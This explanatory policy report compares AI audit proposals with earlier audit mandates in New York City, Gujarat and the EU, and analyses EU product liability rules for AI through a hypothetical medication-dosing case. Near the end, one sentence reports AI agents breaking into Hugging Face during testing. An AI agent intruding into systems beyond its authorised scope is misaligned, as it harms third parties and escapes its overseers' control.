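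A single federal rule would save companies from reconciling different deadlines and reports, and it would cover developers wherever they were based. Critics of the June draft called it "a giveaway to the AI industry" that "blocks responsible state laws," in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Their objection would be stronger if Congress canceled Illinois's audits as soon as it passed a law but federal audits began a year or more later, because developers could have no compulsory audits in between. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement started.

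None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling." Leaving stronger state laws in place wins over the states' defenders but denies the industry the main thing it hoped to get from a federal law. Republicans will have less reason to support a bill that the companies do not want, and so far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.

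### When the government should do the testing

Stein, Gandhi, Kriecherbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries to work out how public and private auditors should divide the work for advanced AI. They found that the best division depends on the conditions, and that three conditions favor a public auditor: high risk to the public, very sensitive information in the audit, and a high cost of checking a company's claims.

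Tests for help with nuclear weapons meet all three conditions. A mistake could be catastrophic, and the tester may need classified knowledge to recognize which answers would really help. The tester may also need a version of the model without its safety filters, which few developers would want to give to a firm that also works for their competitors.

Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the inside of a model. Private firms under public supervision could more efficiently test models from the outside and audit a company's management and security, areas where other industries have long experience. In a jurisdiction the size of the United States, the public body might need hundreds of employees, as public bodies in nuclear safety and the life sciences do.

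None of the federal plans divides the work quite this way. The SAFE AI Act comes closest on testing, because government evaluators would examine the models themselves. The yearly compliance audit in the July FRONTIER Act fits the role for private firms proposed in the study, but the bill would also rely on private IVOs for the hardest judgments about catastrophic risk. Congress could combine the two by having public testers cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and private auditors cover management and record-keeping.

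The comparison with other industries is limited because nuclear inspectors work with physical measurements and decades of accident data, while AI evaluators are still inventing their tests. If Congress gave CAISI the job before it had the staff, developers would either wait months for approval or release their models after a superficial check.

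## What earlier audit mandates achieved

Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, but other governments have required outside audits long enough to show how companies and auditors respond. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, the Indian state of Gujarat requires pollution audits of factories, and the European Union requires audits of the largest online platforms. All three began by having the audited company, or its supplier, hire and pay the auditor. Researchers in Gujarat tested a different arrangement in a randomized experiment.

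### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers "automated employment decision tools," meaning software that scores, ranks or screens people who apply for a job or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. Before using such a tool, an employer must make sure an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell city residents who apply that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

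The required check is mostly arithmetic. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), auditors calculate a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio.

For example, if 200 women and 200 men apply for a job and the software advances 50 women and 80 men, the selection rates are 25% and 40%. The impact ratio for women is 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625, which means a woman was 62.5% as likely as a man to advance. If a tool produces scores rather than decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate.

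Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. A low ratio isn't proof, because an employer may be able to show that the selection method is relevant to the job. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply. An employer with a ratio of 0.625 could publish it and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144.

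### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way.

Two companies could therefore buy the same résumé-scoring software, and only one would need an audit because it ranks candidates mainly by the score, while the other gives equal weight to a recruiter's opinion. Applicants cannot see which method a company uses. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

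To study the law from a job applicant's perspective, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students and gave them a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes. The researchers checked everything the students found, and later emailed the employers to ask what they had missed.

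| | Employers | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the evidence does not support that. An employer without a public audit might:

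- not use such a tool;
- use one but not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit but keep it secret to avoid legal trouble;
- have notified applicants by email or post, where the students could not see it;
- have posted the documents somewhere the students did not find.

Only some of these employers would be violating the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that clearly comply, but cannot tell how many of the rest were required to. Of the 26 employers that completed the follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which may have been true but which nobody outside the companies could check.

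The sample leans toward professional jobs, and the students searched only a few months after enforcement began. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer search for every audit published by early November 2024. It took hundreds of hours and found more audits, 116 in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Much of that software includes automated screening, but not all of it does, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies broke the law either.

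DCWP did not keep a public register, which would have made the audits much easier to find. Some employers put the audit in a website footer or among their privacy notices. Others replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the record researchers would need to see whether a tool was getting fairer.

### Why the published results look so good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but those figures may not be typical of hiring software in New York. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

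Employers have a financial reason not to publish bad audits. A rejected applicant's lawyer or federal regulators could use a published ratio of 0.625 as evidence. The city's fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have stopped using the tool. The favorable numbers in published audits are what one would expect if companies were hiding bad ones, but they don't prove it.

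A published audit can also make a tool look fairer than it is, because many applicants do not state their sex or race and DCWP does not let auditors estimate the missing information. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, its impact ratio is 0.9. But if it also rejects 50 people who did not give their sex, and all 50 are women, the true selection rate for women is 36 out of 150, or 24%, and the ratio is 0.6. That is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that, because of missing data on this scale, many tools that appeared to satisfy the four-fifths rule could be violating it.

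Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is reasonable because a ratio based on a few people mostly reflects chance. But employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios on these grounds, mostly those for Indigenous groups, so the public learns least about some of the people the law was meant to protect.

Merging data from different jobs can hide bias completely. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the first, the software advances 60 men and 30 women; for the second, 30 men and 60 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5. Across both jobs, the software advances 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the combined ratio is 1.0. The city allows audits to pool data this way, even across employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) recommends calculating the ratio separately for each position, as existing employment standards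 already do, and notes that the city's own worked example appears to pool all the data.

These problems persist even though the law specifies the formula. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors must still decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers often cannot help much with access because the software belongs to a vendor with no duties under the law.

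### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test complaints and repeated some of its compliance checks. They concluded that enforcement was "ineffective."

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One reason was that complaints got lost. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for a consulting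 firm that sells these audits.)

Rejected applicants also have little on which to base a complaint. They rarely know that software scored them, and those who do cannot know how much weight the employer gave the score.

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff rechecked that review, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant expertise.

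All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so the department was checking companies that had at least tried to comply. A company that ignored the law entirely, or hid a bad audit, would not have been on the lists.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had forced it to depend on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and misses most of them will see little evidence. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without them, and it would not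 commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

The law has helped by creating a small market for bias audits and giving researchers data they would not otherwise have. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York to comply. Still, nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) now requires a broader study of how such tools affect employees.

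### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The New York researchers had no independent measurements, so they could only guess how many bad results employers were hiding. A team of economists in Gujarat did have independent measurements.

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting factories in Gujarat to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for false reports. The board could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

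Everyone involved nevertheless told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The price alone was suspicious, because factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the exchange rate the researchers used), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently not taking the measurements at all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a new system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

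1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

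Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with what came out of the chimneys and pipes in both groups. The rows on dust show fine-particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, the range where an auditor might place a made-up number.

| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Assigned auditor, paid from the central fund |
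|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

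Many audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had. Duflo and colleagues could therefore rule out that the new system had just attracted more honest auditors. The firms were already capable of accurate work, but the old system had paid them to report inaccurately.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference is due to a few extremely high readings in the old system, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three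 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

This pattern probably arose because the board saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, threatening closure or cutting off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest audit and mostly carried on as before. Better audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was ready to act on the results.

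The experiment cannot show which of the new system's four parts mattered most, because every plant in that group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers think the parts depend on each other, because higher pay without checks would have made dishonest audits more profitable, and auditors who were checked but not randomly assigned would still have wanted a reputation for leniency. The researchers estimated, very tentatively, that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warned that the results could fade over time if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with auditors.

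The regulator's cooperation was essential because, without its authority, no plant would have had to accept an auditor it had not chosen. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the regulator approved the changes in advance and joined the study team.

### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The audit mandate in the EU's Digital Services Act is closer to the AI laws in that it applies to a small number of very large technology companies. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as threats to elections, public health and children.

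The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, must promise not to sell any for the next 12, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Established accounting and consulting firms did much of the work. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, which also carries out bias audits in New York, audited Wikipedia. The auditors generally found that platforms met most of their duties but fell short on some. Under the EU's detailed audit rules, one failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so readers can't tell from that opinion whether a platform had a faulty form or seriously failed to protect children. A company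 that gets anything other than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations and why it rejects any of them.

Researchers have criticized both auditors' incentives and the standards for audits. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford warned in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that auditors who depended on a few giant clients could serve those clients' interests. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in 2024 that audits push platforms to turn difficult judgments about speech into standardized procedures that an auditor can count. An accounting firm can confirm that a platform answered users' appeals on time, but it has no agreed way to measure whether the platform has done enough to reduce the risk to an election. Auditing an AI developer would require judgments closer to the second kind.

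### What carries over to AI developers

Under Gujarat's old rules, auditors falsified nearly three in ten readings, even though the rules limited how long an auditor could keep a client. This is worrying for Illinois, where developers will hire their own auditors and the rules set no such limit.

AI auditors may prove more reliable, because a large accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution laboratory does. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with only a few auditors, but they add that US financial auditing and credit ratings, which a few firms dominate, have still produced unreliable reports. After the Enron scandal, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission urged Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress declined.

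A state could fairly easily copy the first two parts of the Gujarat system, assigned auditors and pooled fees. Random assignment would work even with only four or five qualified firms, because its main purpose is to stop the developer from choosing its auditor. Learning how a developer's systems work takes time, so assignments should probably last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits. With so few auditors, a firm assigned to audit a developer this year might hope to sell it safety testing next year, which would give the firm the same reason to be lenient as if the developer had hired it. The state would need to restrict that other work too, which could drive away some of the few qualified firms.

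Repeat checks are harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, two teams could measure dust in the same chimney with the same equipment and compare both results with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Parts of an AI audit can be checked the same way. If an auditor reports that a model refused 97 of 100 requests for help with hacking, a second team can send the same requests to a saved copy of the model, provided the developer has preserved the exact version and settings. The second team can also look at the logs to confirm that the developer ran a test on the date it claimed.

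Other findings cannot be checked by anything like the repeat reading. When two auditors disagree about a developer's safeguards, the state cannot tell which is wrong. Paying auditors for agreement could then do harm by encouraging each to give the opinion it expects from the others. A state could limit accuracy bonuses to facts that a second team can check, and use the rest of the repeat visits to learn where auditors' judgments differ most.

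New York's coverage problem should be less serious for the largest developers. Illinois's thresholds depend on computing power and revenue rather than on how much weight a manager gives a score, and only a few companies are near them. If one of those companies published no audit, journalists and officials would notice. The problem could be just as serious as in New York if lawmakers extended audits to deployers, because there are far more of them and a hospital or bank could claim, as New York's employers do, that its staff make the real decisions.

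There are also too few developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment on them. It covered 473 plants, enough for the researchers to separate the effect of the new system from chance. A state that changed its audit rules for six or seven developers would have to judge the results case by case. Hiring software is better suited to a trial. New York has thousands of employers and a formula that a second auditor can recalculate, so the city could assign auditors at random for half of the tools and compare the impact ratios they report.

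## Europe's product liability rules for software and AI

The audit laws described so far do not compensate people harmed by AI. From December 9, 2026, people in the European Union will have a stronger right to compensation when software injures them. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A company that sells defective software will be liable for the harm even if it was careful, as sellers of defective toasters already are.

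The directive covers software on a device and software used over the internet. It applies to products put on the market after December 8, a date the EU corrected by one day in May 2026. The old rules still govern earlier products, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software.

### A dosing error

Suppose a woman in Munich takes methotrexate, a drug that arthritis patients normally take once a week. Taking it every day can be fatal. In 2027 she asks a free medical assistant app how often to take her tablets, and it tells her to take them daily. Ten days later she is in the hospital with dangerously few blood cells. A company in Berlin makes the app, which sends her questions to a language model run by a developer in California.

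Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. The patient can sue, and if she died, her heirs could take over the claim. If the app had injured many people, a consumer group could sue for them where national law allows it. The directive still applies even though the app was free, because the Berlin company supplies it as part of its business.

She can recover her medical costs and lost wages, while payment for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of personal data. Countries may not cap the amount a company owes. The old €500 deductible for property damage also disappears, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

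The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Which companies are liable

The Berlin company is liable as the manufacturer. The California developer is liable too if its model was defective and made the app defective, because the model is a component of the app. The patient can demand the full amount from either company, and the companies can then argue about how to divide it. If the Berlin company goes bankrupt, she can still collect the full amount from the developer.

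This solves part of the problem in the hospital example at the start of this report, where the developer was two contracts away from the patient. The patient in Munich does not need a contract with the developer to claim compensation, and the two companies cannot use a contract between them to limit what they owe her.

The developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from the Berlin company's instructions. For example, if the app sent the model an outdated list of doses, only the Berlin company would be liable. But if the list was correct and the model ignored it, both companies would probably be liable.

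Other companies can also become liable:

- A business that puts its own name on the app counts as a manufacturer, even if someone else wrote it.
- So does a business that substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's consent and then supplies it to others.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU.
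- A distributor is liable if no responsible company in the EU can be found and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

A hospital that merely used the app would not normally be on this list, though the patient could still sue it for negligence under national law. The Berlin company could not reduce the damages it owed by showing that the hospital had also made a mistake. It could ask the court to reduce them if the patient had been careless, for instance by ignoring the instruction in the tablets' leaflet to take them once a week.

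### Whether bad advice is a defective product

The companies would probably argue first that the app gave her information, which is not a product. The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it, make this exception for information, including the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had injured a reader. The column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

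The patient could reply that an app is different from a newspaper. The recitals state that software can cause damage "through its execution" and that courts should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The app produced the dosing advice by running, and nobody had written it beforehand. Her argument seems better, because otherwise the directive would protect very few chatbot users, but no court has yet decided the question.

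She also has to show that the app was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's design, instructions and foreseeable uses, and the needs of the people it is meant for. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so the Berlin company could not avoid liability just by printing "this is not medical advice" under every answer.

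Every AI model makes some mistakes, and the directive does not specify how many make a product defective. The company might argue that its app gives correct doses 999 times in 1,000 and that doctors make mistakes too. A court could still decide that the public is entitled to expect a dosing app never to recommend a lethal schedule for a common drug. The patient's case would be especially strong if simply checking the schedule against a standard dosing table would have caught the error.

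Later victims may find it easier to prove a defect, because a court can treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one that an earlier victim proved defective. Everyone who uses the same version of an app arguably has a product from the same series. Companies might object that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer proves little about the next.

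### Getting the company's records

The patient has her chat history, pharmacy receipts and blood tests, while the companies have their test results, the logs of what the app sent to the model and any complaints from other users. Under the directive, she can ask the court to make a defendant disclose relevant evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible.

The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document or attend a hearing. It can also require a company to present complex evidence in an understandable way, which, according to the recitals, may mean compiling a new document. A company could therefore have to explain how it tested the app's dosing advice instead of handing over raw logs. The companies can also request evidence from the patient, such as her full medical history.

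These rules apply only after she has sued, and under the directive, national law determines whether she can get evidence from anyone who is not a defendant. If she sued only the Berlin company, she might never see the developer's tests. This gives her a reason to sue both companies, although a second defendant could make the case slower and more expensive.

### What the court can presume

The patient normally has to prove that she was injured, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused her injury. If she cannot fully prove the defect or the causal link, a court must presume it once she establishes certain facts. The directive allows no such presumption for the injury.

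| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | How it might apply to her |
|---|---|---|
| A defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective | The Berlin company withholds its test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective | The company skipped a check that medical device law requires |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective | The app recommended a schedule that any pharmacist would recognize as dangerous |
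| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury | Daily methotrexate is known to damage the bone marrow, which makes blood cells |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | She would have to explain how the model arrived at its answer |

Her easiest route is probably the safety rules, if she can find a violation. Software that recommends doses may count as a medical device, which would bring it under existing EU safety law. She will have to wait longer to use the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by risk. In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for some AI inside regulated products, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and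 European developments* (2026).

The presumption for obvious malfunctions is less certain to help the patient. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The Berlin company would point out that its app ran normally and gave a clear answer, and the patient would reply that the content of the answer was the malfunction.

The last presumption in the table is the most important one for AI. It may be impossible to explain why a model with billions of parameters gave a particular answer, so strictly requiring proof could defeat almost every claim. The recitals list machine learning among the factors that can make a case too complex for ordinary proof. The patient would have to explain why proof is so difficult, but not how the system works.

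Even though the product uses AI, she must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, which is easier than meeting the usual standard of proof in many countries. She might submit ten similar questions that the same version of the app answered wrongly. The companies can then try to rebut the presumption, perhaps with logs showing that the app told her "weekly" and she misread it, or with medical evidence that another drug caused her symptoms.

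### Updates and learning after the sale

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. That made sense for a ladder, which the manufacturer cannot change after it leaves the factory, but software companies can change their products every week.

The new directive keeps this defense but removes it for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates, as long as the manufacturer still controls them. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates. Suppose the app gave correct methotrexate advice in January, but in March the Berlin company switched to a cheaper model that confuses weekly and daily doses. The company could not avoid liability by proving that the app was safe in January.

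A company does not have to provide updates, but it may have to pay for harm caused by a dangerous flaw it leaves unfixed. If it offers a fix and the user carelessly fails to install it, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. That exception will rarely help companies that run their models in the cloud, because they install the updates themselves.

Some AI systems continue to learn from their users after release. Courts must take this ability into account, and the recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for harm the behavior causes. The manufacturer therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that it never programmed the behavior.

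The law treats a product as new after a large enough change, and a new ten-year period for claims begins. Unless safety law defines such a change differently, it must both create or increase a hazard and alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment. If the Berlin company had launched its app in November 2026, the old rules would apply at first, but a large enough change in 2027 would probably bring the app under the new ones. Companies will have an incentive to describe their updates as minor.

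### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A company also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this the development risk defense. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance or inadequate testing.

This defense could be important for AI because developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. But developers already know that language models sometimes state false things confidently, and a tester could have asked the app about methotrexate in a few seconds. The Berlin company would have a better argument if the error appeared only after an unusual sequence of 40 messages that no known testing method would have found.

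For software, according to the recitals, courts should also consider what people could have discovered while the manufacturer still controlled the product, not just on the day of release. If researchers published the 40-message problem in June and the company left the app unchanged until the patient was injured in September, the defense would probably fail.

Countries may keep existing exceptions to the defense or create new ones for specific types of product. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at a firm that defends companies, report that most national drafts keep the defense but that Finland will continue to exclude it. A Finnish patient could therefore win compensation for an undiscoverable error when a German patient could not.

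### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers physical injury much better than the other kinds of harm that AI causes.

| What an AI system does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes |
| Deletes a freelancer's files for a client | No, because the data are for work |
| Causes a fire that destroys a laptop used for both work and private life | Yes |
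| Destroys a machine that its owner uses only for work | No |
| Loses someone's savings in a bad trade | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Rejects a job applicant because of her sex | No |
| Leaks a patient's medical records | No |

Some of these victims may have claims under other laws, such as contract, discrimination or privacy law, but they may then have to prove fault without the directive's presumptions.

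The exclusion of purely financial loss will matter more as people let AI agents spend money for them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's position, which leaves the bank's customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone but not if it only loses the customer's money.

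The rules exempt free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a business. If a student published a free dosing model as a hobby and the Berlin company built it into its app, the company would be liable to the patient for the model's defects, but the student would not. The exemption does not cover software supplied in exchange for users' personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

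### Late national laws

A directive sets out what national laws must achieve. Until a country passes its own law, a victim generally cannot use the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

Many countries are likely to miss the December 9 deadline. When Lanphear and colleagues checked in September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 of the 27 members had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria had a draft, but as of December 4 its government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament, according to Januschewsky.

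The national laws are supposed to be nearly identical, but Lanphear and colleagues found differences that could affect the outcome of cases. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts of the presumption for complex cases, so a claimant there might only have to show that proof is difficult. The three lawyers doubt that the directive permits dropping the word, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide. They also worry that victims will choose to sue wherever the rules favor them.

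### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of the gaps. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims by businesses and claims for financial loss or discrimination where national law allowed them. It would have covered companies that use AI as well as those that make it.

The proposal would have made fault easier to prove in two ways, without making anyone strictly liable. First, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system even before the victim sued, and presumed carelessness if the company refused. Second, once a victim had proved that a company broke a duty meant to prevent the harm, the court could have presumed that this breach caused the AI system's output.

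A woman rejected for a job by an employer's software cannot use the new product liability rules, because discrimination is not a type of damage they cover. Under the withdrawn proposal, she could have asked a court for the software's test records. If they showed that the employer had ignored a required check for bias, the court could have presumed that this failure influenced her score. She would still have had to show that she lost the job because of the score. She might also never have learned that software had scored her, as New York's experience with hiring software suggests.

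The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave Parliament a different reason in October 2026. He said that the Commission had supported the proposal, but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some of the same issues.

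Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish member of Parliament, also considers the AI Act sufficient and argues that Europe needs less regulation while its developers trail their American and Chinese competitors. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, considers the Act sufficient for the risks of AI agents, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that its fines punish companies without paying victims. This is a good answer to Kokalari, because rules that prevent some injuries don't compensate the people who are still injured. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake."

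Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. The new rules already treat an AI app that injures someone in much the same way, so the comparison is of limited use. Her stronger proposal is a liability law that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The product liability rules would not have helped Hugging Face even if they covered testing, because it is a company. The 2022 proposal might have helped a company in its position, but only if national law gave it a claim based on fault.

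### Why a British taskforce saw no need for a new law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, reached a different conclusion in July 2026. Its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, concludes that English law can already deal with unintentional harm through contracts, negligence and, in some cases, product liability. The statement does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, but its authors' standing will probably make it influential.

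The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes, because the companies in an AI supply chain usually agree in advance who bears which risks. Where there is no contract, victims can sue for negligence, and courts would ask whether the company tested its system properly, added safeguards and could have foreseen the harm. An AI system cannot itself be liable because it is not a legal person.

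English product liability law is much narrower than the EU's. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but the taskforce thinks it usually doesn't cover software on its own. Clyde & Co gives the example of a smart fridge, which the Act may cover because the AI is inside a physical object.

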